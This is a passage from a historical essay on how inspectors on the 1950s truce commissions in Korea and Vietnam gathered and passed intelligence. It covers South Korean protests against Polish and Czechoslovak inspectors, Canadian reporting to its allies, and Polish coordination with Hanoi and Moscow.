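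By then most of the clashes were between South Koreans and the American soldiers guarding the teams. Korean police said that guards had wounded demonstrators with bayonets, and a US Army spokesman called the injuries "self-inflicted". Rhee appealed for peaceful protest on 10 August. A Department of State *Editorial Note* records that his spokesman said the next day that any violence had come from American weapons. Dulles told reporters that he sympathised with South Korean concern about the communist inspectors but that the Command was obliged to protect them.

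The teams stayed after the deadline, though in smaller numbers. The commission itself had proposed a reduction in May, and by November teams remained at only three southern ports. At one of these, Kunsan, three Polish officers boarded an American military plane on 7 November to return to headquarters. The plane hit a mountainside, killing them and the 22-year-old pilot. The Chinese and North Koreans suggested accusing the South Koreans, or even the Americans, of sabotage. According to Przystanek Historia's *Deaths of Polish communist officers in Korea*, the Command publicly blamed the weather and did not disclose that the pilot was inexperienced and had ignored the forecast, because it expected communist delegates to exploit any admission.

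In December a group of visiting American congressmen persuaded Rhee to promise to try to stop the demonstrations for three months while Washington looked for a way to remove the teams. The Federation of Patriotic Organizations, which had been calling for the protests, announced a halt on the day of their visit, though the embassy suspected that the decision predated the visit. These details are in McClurkin (1955), *Memorandum From the Director of the Office of Northeast Asian Affairs (McClurkin)*. Many of the demonstrators were no doubt sincere, having lived through an invasion from the North less than four years before the first attacks on the teams. But the protests could stop so quickly that it is hard to see them as simply a spontaneous response to spying.

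### What Washington wanted

American officials wanted the teams gone well before the largest demonstrations. In early September 1954, the State Department told its embassies in Bern and Stockholm to urge the Swiss and Swedes to leave the commission. A week later Hull, the head of the United Nations Command, went further and proposed declaring the armistice's provisions on the commission void. In *Memorandum by the Commander in Chief, Far East (Hull)*, Hull (1954) gave communist obstruction in the North as his reason. He also warned that South Korea might stage an attack to drag the United States back into the war. Removing the inspectors would at least take away one of Rhee's grievances.

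The other reason was that paragraph 13(d) of the armistice barred new types of weapons. On 2 February 1955 the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended getting rid of both the commission and the limits on reinforcements. At a meeting with the State Department two days later, their chairman, Admiral Arthur Radford, explained that he was worried that a clash over the inspectors would endanger the Command's troops, and that the North was building up its forces while American equipment in Korea, particularly aircraft, became obsolete. The department's legal adviser asked whether he wanted relief from certain restrictions in the armistice. Radford said yes, and nobody in the recorded discussion mentioned spying.

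The diplomats shared the military's aim but wanted someone else to act first. The United States had fought in Korea alongside fifteen other countries, and abandoning part of the armistice on its own would have embarrassed them all. According to a Department of State *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* from early 1955, if the Swiss and Swedes withdrew from the commission or agreed to station their people in the Demilitarized Zone between the armies, the Command would treat this as authority to move the Poles and Czechoslovaks there too. By August, officials were also considering ending inspections in the South and ejecting the Poles and Czechoslovaks, by force if necessary, which was one of the options in Sebald's *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*.

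South Korean pressure did not always help this effort. Dulles thought that threats like Won's could delay or even prevent a Swiss and Swedish withdrawal, because neither government wanted to act under pressure. According to a Department of State telegram, American officials told their allies after the August demonstrations that it might now be harder to accept the commission's own proposal for fewer teams, since doing so would look like giving way under duress. Canada and France also worried about how it would look to remove inspectors in the face of mob violence.

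However, the demonstrations strengthened the military's case for acting soon. Until December, the Defense Department's best argument had been that a riot might end with American soldiers fighting the people they were there to protect. Rhee's promise of three quiet months weakened that argument but also created a deadline. The department insisted that the teams could not continue as they were after 8 March 1956, when the three months ended, according to the *Letter From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Robertson)*. Walter Robertson, who ran East Asian policy at the State Department, asked for more time because he believed Sweden was close to persuading the communists to withdraw the teams by agreement.

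That winter Radford was already telling the State Department that the real problem was now paragraph 13(d), the weapons clause, and he stressed the need for new planes. Robertson agreed about the equipment but wanted some delay between removing the teams and dealing with the clause, according to the Department of State minutes.

On 9 April 1956 China proposed a conference on Korean unification and the withdrawal of foreign troops, and made any settlement over the commission depend on it. Robertson took this as the end of the Swedish effort. In *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs* (Robertson, 1956), he advised Dulles that the Command should remove the Czechs and Poles from the South on its own authority, on the grounds that the communists had obstructed the commission and broken the limits on reinforcements. He did not propose to accuse them of spying.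 He also advised against raising the replacement of obsolete equipment yet, because it would "confuse the discussion", though he expected it to need action soon. Dulles approved this advice.

On 31 May the Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the South. According to the Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the decision, the Command's report to the UN described this as a "remedial step" by one party to a contract that the other had broken. The report said the suspension would last as long as the communists remained in default. The teams left the southern ports in June and the northern ones soon afterwards. From then on the commission could work only in the Demilitarized Zone, a strip four kilometres wide. A year later, in June 1957, the Command announced that it would no longer observe paragraph 13(d) either.

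### Was the spying a pretext?

In his 2025 article, Hańderek argues that the spying was real and that South Korea and the United States used it to curb the commission.

The argument is convincing for South Korea, whose government made the spying charge repeatedly and in public but wanted more than the removal of spies. Its August ultimatum covered whole teams, including the Swiss and Swedish officers, whom nobody in Seoul was accusing. In a letter in February 1955, the foreign minister had assured the American ambassador that his government objected to the spying communist members and not to the commission itself. But he also wrote that only the commission's complete dissolution would satisfy his government, because the communists could go on spying even from the Demilitarized Zone. That demand would make sense if espionage was the main worry, but it also suited a government whose prime minister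 considered the whole armistice void.

The crowds seem to have targeted delegations for belonging to the communist bloc. Demonstrators in Pusan shot at Czechoslovaks, although there is much less evidence of intelligence work by the Czechoslovaks in those years than by the Poles. A Polish delegation with no spies in it would probably have attracted the same protests, because it would still have represented a communist state that had supported the North in the war.

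The case that spying was the main concern is weaker for Washington. American officials did use the fear of spying to justify isolating the Poles and Czechoslovaks, and they reminded the South Koreans that they had done so. But the isolation was in place by December 1954, and Dulles and his officials then treated espionage as largely under control. They still kept trying to remove the teams for another seventeen months. If spying had been their main concern, isolating the delegates under house arrest should have made removal less urgent, yet the Joint Chiefs pressed harder for it in early 1955 than before.

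The official justification of 1956 did not mention spying, but this is weak evidence that spying mattered little. Robertson also deliberately left out the weapons question, which mattered a great deal. Espionage would also have been an awkward legal argument, because the inspectors were entitled to most of what they learned at the ports, whereas obstruction in the North was a plain breach. The confidential papers are better evidence, since officials had no need to be tactful in them. In those papers, officials discuss obsolete aircraft, northern rearmament and the risk of riots at length, and raise spying mainly when dealing with South Korean complaints.

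These other causes are hard to separate. If Hańderek is right that Polish and Czechoslovak obstruction helped the North bring in MiGs, the Americans wanted to escape paragraph 13(d) partly because communist delegates protected the North, rather than because of their spying in the South. Rhee was hostile to the armistice before the commission existed.

We can't isolate the effect of the Polish intelligence officers between 1953 and 1956, because all the other causes also pushed toward closing the sites. From the evidence, I think the sites would have closed even without the officers.

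Espionage had its clearest effect earlier, in late 1954, when the Command confined the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors, a decision Dulles tied directly to spying. It is unclear whether the spying charges hastened or delayed the closure itself. The charges helped bring out the crowds that made the Pentagon impatient, but they also made the Swiss, the Swedes and the State Department reluctant to be seen giving in to them.

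## What did Canadian delegates in Indochina pass to their allies?

Canada promised to share information with the United States before it had agreed to join the Indochina commissions. On 23 July 1954, two days after the Geneva conference ended, its ambassador in Washington, Arnold Heeney, called on Robert Murphy, the deputy under secretary of state. According to the American note-taker's *Memorandum of Conversation* (Sturm, 1954), Heeney said his government had learned of its invitation from the newspapers and was inclined to accept out of duty, but first wanted to know that Washington approved. Murphy said the Americans were delighted, though they would never have wished such a burden on Canada.

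The published record then has an ellipsis, after which Murphy expresses confidence in Heeney and his government and says he believes "such a private arrangement" would benefit both countries. The published text does not explain what the arrangement was.

James Eayrs, a Canadian historian, used the Canadian papers for his 1983 book, *Indochina: Roots of Complicity*. *The Untold Story* (Virdee, 2009), a thesis on the Canadian foreign ministry's intelligence work, relies heavily on his findings. Before Canada accepted membership of the truce commission on 27 July, Heeney told the State Department that the Canadian delegation would provide intelligence it collected in the field. Lester Pearson, the foreign minister, had Heeney warn that Canada would have to reconsider passing on anything if the Americans discussed this in public.

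Eayrs thought Canada made the offer to win American support for its membership. The American record fits this, since Heeney spent much of the meeting seeking reassurance. At the end he asked, off the record, whether Canada could "get away with" refusing. Murphy thought it could, but questioned whether a refusal would serve the free world. Heeney also asked for information about Indochina, and the Americans promised him reports from their diplomatic posts.

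It was unusual for Canada to offer intelligence without being asked, as it did in 1954. By contrast, when the United States closed its embassy in Havana in January 1961, the State Department asked for Canadian reports on Cuba, according to research by Don Munton that Virdee cites.

### The instructions of 28 July

Five days after Heeney's visit, Robert MacKay, the acting head of the Department of External Affairs, signed a letter of instructions for the Canadians leaving for the commissions' first meetings, in New Delhi. He wrote that everyone would correctly assume Canada had a Western outlook, but that its representatives should do their utmost to maintain "an attitude of judicial impartiality". They were to keep allies informed when appropriate without letting them direct Canada's decisions.

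MacKay gave a practical reason for impartiality. Canada needed Indian votes, and the Indians would listen more readily to a delegation they thought objective and fair. He also told the delegates to avoid giving an "impression of partiality", which they could do even if they favoured one side. But he said Canada favoured no cause beyond the proper execution of the Geneva agreements, and there is no reason to think he was insincere.

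The "Reporting" section of the same letter said that Canada had an "obligation and desire" to keep Britain, Australia, New Zealand, the United States and France informed. To save work in Ottawa, the delegates were to write their reports in a form that they could show to these governments. Anything more sensitive could go in a second telegram marked "for Canadian eyes only". The delegates were also to tell Ottawa what they had already given to the five governments' local representatives.

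France's place on this list is awkward because it was one of the two parties the Vietnam commission was supposed to supervise. MacKay's letter made no similar provision for the other party, the Viet Minh.

In the letter, MacKay wrote about keeping friends informed of the commissions' work, which any allied government might do. The reporting section gave no instruction to study the Viet Minh army, so Virdee reads a little too much into the letter in treating it as explicit authority to provide intelligence. The evidence for that kind of intelligence work comes from two slightly later sources.

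The earlier one is in the papers that accompany "But the Story Was True", a research note by the historian Timothy Andrews Sayle. The documents Sayle cites are in *Canadian Intelligence Activities in Vietnam*, an online collection from Canada Declassified at the University of Toronto. They include *JIC 397th Meeting Intelligence Requirements Indochina*, from Canada's Joint Intelligence Committee, which the collection's index dates to 5 August 1954. An intelligence requirement states what a government wants its collectors to find out, so the committee was discussing what it wanted from Indochina eight days after MacKay's letter and before the Vietnam commission had started work in Hanoi.

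The other source is Pearson, who told John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, in December 1954 that Canada's officers on the commission "had been secretly instructed" to use every opportunity to observe military preparations in Viet Minh territory. Merchant (1954) recorded the remark in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Officers checking for illegal weapons would have looked for much the same things anyway, so the instruction may not have changed the Canadians' daily work much. But as Merchant recorded it, the instruction covered only one of the two parties.

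### How a report travelled

Most reports originated with soldiers. Blair Seaborn, who became Canada's commissioner in Vietnam in 1964, told Virdee that he had only a handful of civilians from External Affairs. At least 70 to 75 per cent of the delegation were military officers, most of them in inspection teams around North and South Vietnam. They watched ports and airfields, talked to local people and noted what they saw on the road. Virdee found nothing to suggest that Canada intercepted communications in Indochina after the Second World War.

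The officers' observations went to the Canadian delegation as well as into the commission's reports. The military staff compiled them into a *Monthly Intelligence Review*, while the diplomats wrote telegrams and dispatches about politics and the commission's business. MacKay's instructions also allowed the delegation to pass information to allied diplomats in Indochina. One Canadian representative briefed the Americans in Hanoi on how the Viet Minh were stopping people from leaving for the South.

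In Ottawa, External Affairs used the delegates' political reporting and could send it on through its embassies. The Joint Intelligence Bureau (JIB), part of the Department of National Defence until the 1960s, handled much of the rest. Eayrs found unusually clear evidence that the bureau shared material with allies: a memorandum marked "Passed to UK-US-Australian agencies by JIB".

Canada Declassified's *Indochina (CDVN)*, the index to the documents Sayle used, lists four issues of a compilation called "Items of Economic and Topographical Intelligence from Canadian Sources", dated between January 1958 and the summer of 1961. A list of the bureau's intelligence requirements for Vietnam dates from October 1961. So the bureau told people what it wanted to know, as the intelligence committee had done in 1954, as well as forwarding what arrived from Saigon and Hanoi.

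Canadian reporting reached the allies by different routes. For Britain, the bureau had a liaison officer in London, with whom it exchanged telegrams in December 1961 under the address "CANRESEARCH London". Ottawa produced three papers that month on sharing its Indochina reporting with the British. MacKay had already named Britain as a recipient in 1954, so the discussion probably concerned new material or a new procedure, though the original arrangement may have lapsed.

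The bureau could deal with the United States through its embassy in Ottawa. R. L. McGibbon of the bureau corresponded with Rolfe Kingsley in 1963 and 1964. The index entry *R. L. McGibbon (JIB) to Rolfe Kingsley, Attache, United States Embassy* identifies Kingsley as an attaché, a title embassies often gave to intelligence officers but also to many other people. Kingsley wrote to McGibbon twelve days after the date of a paper called *Canadian Intelligence Collection in Vietnam*, 31 July 1963.

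Australia received reports through its foreign intelligence service, ASIS. Brian Toohey and William Pinwill, who wrote a history of the service, claim that its main business with the Canadians was acquiring their reports on North Vietnam in the early 1960s. They say Canadian members of the commission produced these reports "discreetly".

The State Department also gave Ottawa its post reports, as it had promised Heeney. Eayrs believed the reports were meant to help Canadian commissioners argue the American case inside the three commissions. Ottawa may have wanted them only for background, since it had very few people who knew anything about Indochina. Even so, a commissioner who relied on American reports would have tended to see a dispute as the Americans did.

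### What the reports contained

Eayrs sorted the material into three kinds. One was news of the commissions, including pending complaints and what the other delegations were likely to do. The United States was training and equipping armies in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, and the communist side complained to the commissions about these programmes. A Canadian who warned the Americans of such a complaint would have given them time to prepare a defence.

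In a conversation with Dulles in December 1954, Pearson casually described how the other delegations were behaving. He said the Poles had been fairly cooperative at first but were becoming much more difficult, and were answering every complaint "from our side" with more complaints from the Viet Minh. He thought the Indians had been good on the whole but leaned over backwards to appear neutral. Merchant was summarising, so "our side" may not be Pearson's wording. Still, Canada's delegation was supposed to act as a judge, and its foreign minister was giving his view of the other members to the main backer of one party.

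A second kind of report covered conditions in the North. The United States had no diplomats in Hanoi for most of this period, but the commission's members had to travel there regularly. Seaborn recalled that the Americans wanted to know about the economy, the political situation and morale. Such reports could also bear directly on the ceasefire, which allowed civilians to move between the two zones for up to 300 days. The Canadian who briefed the Americans in Hanoi described how officials delayed a commission team until the officials had dispersed a group of refugees.

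The third kind of information was military. In the same conversation with Dulles, Pearson reported that his officers had seen no clear signs that the Viet Minh were preparing to fight again, but that they could not supervise the whole Chinese border. The country was too rough and transport too scarce for the teams to cover more than three or four main ports of entry, and they met obstacles even there. Pearson partly blamed the French, who he thought were using helicopters and light aircraft for less important things.

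Some of the military reporting was mundane. One *Monthly Intelligence Review* reported work to enlarge the airfield at Pakse, in southern Laos, and three small Laotian navy craft moored in the river there, one of them with a heavy machine gun. The pro-Western royal government held Pakse, so the Americans hardly needed a Canadian truce observer to learn this.

Other subjects were closer to what an intelligence service would want. In May 1956 the State Department asked whether the commission knew of Chinese, Czech and East German military technicians arriving in North Vietnam. It also asked about reports of military personnel moving into the Chinese and Soviet embassies in Hanoi. The first question concerned a possible breach of the ceasefire, which the commission had reason to investigate. The second had a less obvious connection to the commission's work.

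Passing information to allies became more sensitive after the United States began bombing the North in 1965. Alje Vennema, a doctor who headed Canada's medical services in South Vietnam, wrote in 1971 that from the summer of 1965 the Canadians gave the Americans "any tidbits" they thought important. When American planes bombed oil tanks outside Hanoi, he wrote, members of the Canadian delegation there photographed the tanks from the ground. Vennema was working in the South, so he may have heard about the photographs from others. Virdee writes that the delegation also photographed bomb-damaged areas, roads, bridges and storage facilities.

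If Vennema was right, the commission's inspectors had moved some way from their original job. In 1954 a Canadian officer who looked for a military build-up was gathering evidence about the ceasefire, even if Ottawa also used his report for other purposes. Photographs of a burning oil depot could also have been evidence for the commission, since it considered the bombing too. But the Americans could use them to help judge whether a raid had worked and whether the target needed another.

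### Keeping the CIA at a distance

Canada did limit the arrangement. Around 1956, the Central Intelligence Agency asked to debrief commission members when they came home from Indochina. Heeney supported the idea, but Jules Léger, by then head of External Affairs, turned it down and wrote that he preferred to continue the policy of "not permitting CIA direct access to our officers".

Léger's rule gave Ottawa more control over the information. If an officer wrote a report for Ottawa, Canadian officials could remove anything they did not want the Americans to see, and they knew exactly what they had handed over. In an interview, a CIA officer could ask follow-up questions, suggest what the next observer should look for, or form a relationship that outlasted the posting. The rule also made it easier for the government to say that its truce observers did not work for a foreign intelligence service.

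The rule had gaps from the start. Eayrs found exceptions, and Ottawa seems to have worried less about American diplomats than about the CIA. In November 1956 the State Department debriefed a former Canadian commissioner in Laos. Some years later Ottawa quietly relaxed the rule, and a CIA officer regularly visited Ottawa to talk to delegates who had just come home.

No published source explains the change. The CIA probably wanted more of these interviews as the United States became more involved in Vietnam, and the Canadians may have seen little point in refusing them when they were already sending the reports. The change also mattered less for the commission than it might seem, because an officer returning home could no longer be asked to collect information, though he could still describe the colleagues and places his successor would be dealing with.

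By 1962 the practice had come to the attention of a high level of government. On 21 March officials prepared a memorandum for the Intelligence Policy Committee entitled "Intelligence Gathering Activities of the Canadian Delegation", according to the catalogue entry for Canada Declassified's *Memorandum for the Intelligence Policy Committee* (1962). Whatever the government later told the public, its officials used that title to describe part of the delegation's work as intelligence gathering.

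### The disclosures and the denials

The details became public gradually. On 31 July 1965 the Globe and Mail, a Toronto newspaper, reported that the Americans had changed policies and tactics because of Canadian reports from North Vietnam. It also wrote about the dispatches from Seaborn, who was then carrying American messages to Hanoi while serving as commissioner.

In May 1967, Gerald Clark, an associate editor of the Montreal Star who had just returned from Vietnam, published a more damaging account. He wrote that Canadian officers were "functioning as spies" when they should have been acting as international civil servants. According to Clark, they were informants for American intelligence agencies and were passing on what they saw in the North, including how effective American bombing was. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation also alleged that the American embassy in Saigon was receiving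 reports before Ottawa did.

Paul Martin, the foreign minister, replied on 10 May. *I.C.C. Canadians Allegedly Spied* (The Press, 1967) reported him as saying that the Canadians "are not engaged in any clandestine or spying activities". The government described their work as "quasi-diplomatic" and said it included observing local conditions and talking to the authorities in both halves of the country. In the House of Commons Tommy Douglas, the leader of the New Democratic Party, asked more specifically whether Canadian military personnel had ever handed photographs, tape recordings or other information to the United States. Pearson, now prime minister, denied that the delegation was conducting clandestine operations.

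That did not answer Douglas's question, on which the files leave little doubt. Canada had offered the information in 1954, the Joint Intelligence Bureau had passed reports to American, British and Australian agencies, and a CIA officer had interviewed returning members. These papers are mostly older than Clark's story, so they cannot prove what officers were doing in the spring of 1967, and Virdee could not establish when the sharing stopped. But Seaborn and Vennema both described it as continuing in the mid-1960s, and there is no sign that anyone in Ottawa had ordered it to stop.

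The denial of "clandestine or spying activities" is more defensible. The Canadians served openly as Canadian officers and diplomats, and the published evidence does not show that any of them secretly worked for another service, recruited agents or broke into anything. Even Eayrs, who had done more than anyone else to document the practice, told Virdee in a 2003 telephone interview, "You can call it spying if you want, but it's not".

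But part of the arrangement was secret. Pearson had told the Americans to keep quiet about it, and had told Dulles that the officers' instructions were secret. When he was asked about the arrangement in 1967, he knew as much about it as anyone. His answer could be literally true only because he used "clandestine" to describe how the officers collected information, not what their government had told them to collect or who received it.

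Clark's charge was also weak, because the delegates were never international civil servants and anyone familiar with the Geneva agreements would have expected the Canadians to report to Ottawa. The serious complaint was that they also served a foreign government that was by then bombing one of the parties.

The broadcaster's allegation about the embassy in Saigon is plausible for at least some reports. MacKay's letter shows that he assumed from the beginning that delegates would give information directly to allied representatives in the region and tell Ottawa afterwards. This does not prove that the embassy regularly read full reports first. The Canadian papers also do not support the Globe and Mail's larger claim that the reports changed American tactics. Supporting that claim would require evidence from the American side.

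The subject was still troublesome in January 1970, when Mitchell Sharp, Martin's successor, wrote to the chairman of the parliamentary committee on external affairs and defence. Canada Declassified includes that letter with the intelligence papers. According to the abstract of Sayle's research note, the newly released records add information and "confirm old assumptions" about what the Canadians had been doing.

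### Was any of it useful?

Douglas Ross, who published a history of Canada's Vietnam policy in 1984, did not dispute that the delegation collected and shared intelligence, but he thought it was only "marginally significant". In his view, North Vietnamese obstruction made it doubtful that the teams ever learned anything particularly important. Officials took them on guided tours, and the teams could have learned more about the army from May Day parades and admiring articles in the Northern press.

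Virdee replies that Ross overlooks the delegation's access to a country that Americans could not enter, and that its photographs of bomb damage, bridges and storage sites were strategic intelligence valuable to the American war effort. Access was necessary but not sufficient, because an inspector on a guided tour may still see nothing that matters. Settling the point would require American assessments of what the Canadian reports contributed, and Virdee does not cite any.

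Pearson's comments to Dulles in 1954 support Ross on the subject of weapons crossing the Chinese border. The Canadians could not watch most of that border, so they were poorly placed to count the weapons. In the introduction to the collection by Lansdowne and colleagues, Brendan Kelly likewise writes that the Northern government showed the commission only what it chose to. Ross is therefore probably right about troop numbers and new weapons, because North Vietnam had good reason to hide them and commission teams needed permission to inspect them.

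Ross's argument is less persuasive for other subjects. A government cannot easily hide a road from someone driving on it, or the general state of its capital's shops from people who live there. The Joint Intelligence Bureau's compilations covered economic and topographical matters, where a modest observation could be useful and years of them more so. Ross's point about obstruction also does not apply to the commission's own business. The Canadians did not need North Vietnam's permission to learn what the Polish and Indian commissioners were saying, because they attended the same meetings.

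The allies' behaviour suggests they found the reports worth having. The State Department sent specific questions, a CIA officer travelled to Ottawa for interviews, and ASIS apparently cared more about these reports than about anything else it got from Canada. None of this took the recipients much effort, and intelligence services often collect things they hardly use. But American intelligence never managed to recruit a spy inside the Hanoi government or break its high-level codes, so even a mediocre observer in Hanoi was useful.

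British reporting from Hanoi is another example of how information from people in the city could reach the top of government. Officers of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, served at the British consulate-general there between 1965 and 1972. According to *This Secret Town* (2017), President Johnson and Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, were both avid readers of their reports on the effects of the bombing. The Canadians were therefore not the only Western source in Hanoi, and it would be a mistake to credit them with the influence of the British reports.

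The Canadian material was most likely useful background that rarely contained secrets. That would also explain why Ottawa could produce it for so long without recruiting anyone or stealing anything.

### Did it make Canada a worse judge?

Canada's voting record suggests that passing information to its allies did not simply make it America's representative. Kelly points out that the Canadians were willing to censure South Vietnam for violations, whereas Canadian diplomats who served alongside the Poles had trouble remembering a Polish vote against the North. In 1962, the year of the memorandum on intelligence gathering, Canada and India issued a special report that found North Vietnam responsible for sending men and arms to attack the South. The report also went against American interests by finding that US military aid to the South amounted to a de facto alliance, which the Geneva agreements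 did not allow.

By 1965 Canada was less neutral. When India and Poland reported on the American air raids, the Canadians added a minority statement arguing that the bombing should be seen in the context of the North's campaign against the South, though they did not condone it. Their argument was reasonable, since the commission had found evidence of that campaign and India was refusing to release a legal report about it. The argument was also close to the American government's position.

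The reporting may have had little to do with this drift. Canadian diplomats arrived with a Western outlook, as MacKay had written, and their experience of the commission often strengthened it. *Six mois à Hanoi* (Kelly 2018) gives the example of Marcel Cadieux, a devout Catholic and convinced anti-communist who spent the commission's first months mostly in North Vietnam. Cadieux headed External Affairs from 1964 to 1970 and worked behind the scenes against public criticism of the American war. By 1965 an estimated 23 per cent of Canada's diplomats had served on the Vietnam commission, and most had come home critical of the North and sympathetic to American efforts to support the South.

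Historians and other writers have disagreed about how to describe this. Eayrs, Charles Taylor and Victor Levant accused Canada of complicity in the American war. Ross argued that Canada used its place on the commission to moderate American policy. Kelly notes that later historians have mostly rejected the charge of complicity in favour of accounts in which Canada both supported its ally and wanted to prevent a wider war. Ross also dismissed the idea that Canada should have been objective as a myth peculiar to journalists and left-liberal academics. But MacKay, who was neither, had told the delegation to be judicially impartial.

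The arrangement damaged impartiality because Canada helped judge complaints about American military programmes while telling the Americans about the commission's business and receiving American reports in return. Even a scrupulous commissioner in that position has private contact with only one side. Virdee writes only that Canadian information "could have warned" the Americans of coming discussions. In Korea, secret minutes show communist delegates helping their hosts delay a particular inspection, but Virdee cites no Canadian equivalent. The evidence therefore shows that Canada had a standing opportunity to help one party, but doesn't prove that it spoiled any investigation.

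It is also hard to show that the sharing reduced the commission's access. North Vietnam was already restricting the teams in the first year, long before newspapers reported the sharing. Seaborn thought that the other delegations, especially the Poles, "perfectly well knew what we were doing". The Canadians assumed that the Poles were collecting information about the South for Moscow, and neither delegation raised the matter because, as Seaborn put it, they had "enough wrangling about the Commission".

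South Korea had used accusations of spying to demand that inspectors leave. Canadian newspapers published similar accusations about Vietnam, but North Vietnam, which had the most reason to object, did not insist that the Canadians leave. According to Kelly's introduction, neither North nor South Vietnam wanted them to go when Seaborn and others pressed Ottawa to withdraw from the commission in 1965. By then the commission was supervising very little, but both governments still had other uses for it.

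## What did the Polish and Indian delegations in Vietnam report, and to whom?

Poland joined the Vietnam commission because Moscow told it to. Warsaw accepted on 23 July 1954, the day after the invitation arrived, and had begun preparing before the Geneva conference published its results. In *Working with the Enemy* (2014), the historian Jarema Słowiak finds little sign in the delegation's files of the doubts that the Canadian government had. The Polish government expected to gain prestige abroad, and standing within the Soviet bloc for being trusted to protect a new communist state.

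The Polish delegation's political line was to defend the communist side. *The Role of the International Commission for Supervision and Control in Vietnam* (Słowiak, 2019) describes its job in the North as being a "shield". The Canadians expected the communist powers to dictate the Polish commissioner's every move, but Słowiak found no documents that suggest this. Commissioners received instructions in Warsaw, consulted officials in Moscow and Beijing on their way to Vietnam, and then made their own decisions. Słowiak thinks Moscow cared too little about Indochina before the Kennedy years to supervise them closely.

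This is quite different from Korea, where the delegates took orders from Chinese officers. Some of the difference may come from the sources, since Słowiak relied mainly on the Polish foreign ministry's files, which may not include everything the delegates agreed with their hosts in Hanoi.

The Polish delegation was not equipped to carry out detailed orders. Przemysław Ogrodziński, its first commissioner, told Warsaw that it functioned only through "simply unbelievable improvisations". He had to borrow money from the North Vietnamese, and few of his officers spoke English or French. The defence ministry had also sent officers one or two ranks below their counterparts, so a Polish captain might face a Canadian major and an Indian colonel. Polish inspectors complained that such officers were too docile. Some signed "politically incorrect reports" despite precise instructions from Ogrodziński,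 and were sent back to Poland.

Ogrodziński's delegation helped the North mainly by delaying inspections. When an inspection might expose a violation, the Poles raised procedural objections to give local officials time to prepare, as their colleagues in Korea had done at Uiju airfield. The Canadians would then press the Indians to set out quickly, and if the Indians agreed, the Poles usually gave way. Sherwood Lett, the first Canadian commissioner, told his foreign minister that Ogrodziński or someone of similar views was "consulting with and advising" the Northern government. Słowiak says the Polish archives support Lett's claim.

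### Advice about the Catholics

The best-documented Polish advice concerned the flight of Catholics to the South. The commission counted almost 893,000 people who left the North. According to *The Catholic Question in North Vietnam* (Trân 2005), North Vietnam's leaders turned to Poland for advice because it was a communist country with a powerful Catholic church.

Most of the advice came from the Polish embassy. Tomasz Pietka, the first ambassador, arrived in Hanoi in December 1954 and reported a month later that the Vietnamese "very often" asked the embassy for help. He thought some local officials were making things worse by refusing people's requests to leave without saying why. He also told the party to involve the Fatherland Front, a broader coalition under its control, in its propaganda among Catholics. In April 1955 two Polish priests and a Catholic editor came for six weeks at Hanoi's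 request. One of their tasks was to calm the panic about leaving, and the larger aim was to prepare for the national elections due in July 1956.

None of these advisers sat on the commission, but Jerzy Grudziński did, and that April he was reporting to Warsaw on the same exodus, which he blamed partly on "fanatical groups", the clergy and the French. Poland was therefore helping the North persuade people to stay and also helping to judge whether the North was stopping them from leaving. Pietka had criticised the unexplained refusals, and a Polish ship carried some of the Catholics south, so the advice was not simply to obstruct. Still, a Catholic who complained to the commission had reason to doubt that its Polish member would be impartial.

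### The agreement on "not activating" the commission

By 1963 the commission was doing very little, and Poland wanted to keep it that way. Mieczysław Maneli, a law professor who had been the delegation's legal adviser in 1954–55, returned that year as commissioner. Gnoinska's *Poland and Vietnam, 1963* draws mainly on his cables to Warsaw. On 20 May he acknowledged "repeated instructions about not activating the Commission" and said he would strictly follow them, but added that North Vietnamese wishes and Soviet opinion forced him into certain manoeuvres.

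He then went to Hanoi for talks with Pham Van Dong, the prime minister, Xuan Thuy, the foreign minister, and Suren Tovmassian, the Soviet ambassador. His report of 29 May, published as *Secret Telegram from Maneli (Saigon) to Spasowski (Warsaw)* (1963), records agreement that they should keep the commission inactive, but that for tactical reasons the Poles should occasionally raise certain subjects, including American intervention in the South, even if they did not pursue them to the end.

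Another issue was chemical weapons, by which they meant the herbicides that American forces were spraying. Hanoi was very pleased with how Maneli had handled this. A letter from the commission might be useful as propaganda. The Indian and Canadian delegates were embarrassed because they were putting the matter off while they waited for legal opinions from their capitals. Avoiding such a serious complaint would also make it harder for them to press their own.

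So Hanoi and the Soviet ambassador had a say in what Poland put on the commission's agenda. The cables are weaker evidence that Poland consulted them before individual votes, and there can't have been many votes, because Maneli wrote that October that the commission had met three times in his eight months in Vietnam. But Warsaw did expect regular consultation, and in September it told him to keep close ties with Hanoi on commission matters and to ask Warsaw before any important step. That is closer control than Słowiak found for the 1950s, although by then the ministry was angry with Maneli for meeting privately with the South Vietnamese president's brother.

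Hanoi probably had two reasons for wanting a commission that existed but did nothing. An active commission might issue another report against the North, like the one India and Canada issued in 1962. But if the commission closed, the communist side would lose its delegation in Saigon. No communist government recognised South Vietnam, so none had an embassy there.

### What went to Hanoi, Warsaw and Moscow

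The North Vietnamese wanted the Poles in Saigon to gather information for them. Everyone at the May meetings considered political "probes" in the South particularly important and perhaps the most urgent task. They expected more Southern officials and foreign diplomats to seek contact with the Poles as American policy ran into trouble. Pham Van Dong and Xuan Thuy told Maneli what to emphasise in these conversations, and Maneli promised to refer anything new to Warsaw for instructions.

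Maneli's instructions, which Gnoinska quotes at length, came on 4 June. He was not to do anything outside the commission's work, whatever the Vietnamese asked, and was not to mediate. But he could tell the North Vietnamese what the embassies in Saigon were thinking, preferably orally and in Hanoi, making clear that this was a friendly gesture and not his duty. Canada's 1954 instructions had allowed much the same thing, though in writing.

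Maneli's fullest reports went to the foreign ministry in cipher. Clerks in Warsaw deciphered his telegram of 29 May the following evening and circulated it to eleven people, including the foreign minister. In October he sent a long assessment of the Buddhist protests in the South, American policy towards President Ngo Dinh Diem, French efforts to exploit the quarrel between them, and Hanoi's intentions. He reported on Poland's friends as well as its opponents, noting, for example, that Northern propaganda attacked Diem and the Americans but spared Diem's brother, Ngo Dinh Nhu.

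Some of this material reached Moscow. Maneli wrote in his memoirs that he had copied many of his cables to Moscow and Hanoi, which could mean the Polish embassies there or the two governments. He also spoke in person to Tovmassian, who told him in May that Polish information had become more important because Soviet relations with North Vietnam had changed. Hanoi had sent some messages to Saigon and the West without telling the Soviets. The Canadians were probably right that the Poles were watching the South for Moscow, but Moscow also wanted their help keeping track of North Vietnam.

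### Military intelligence

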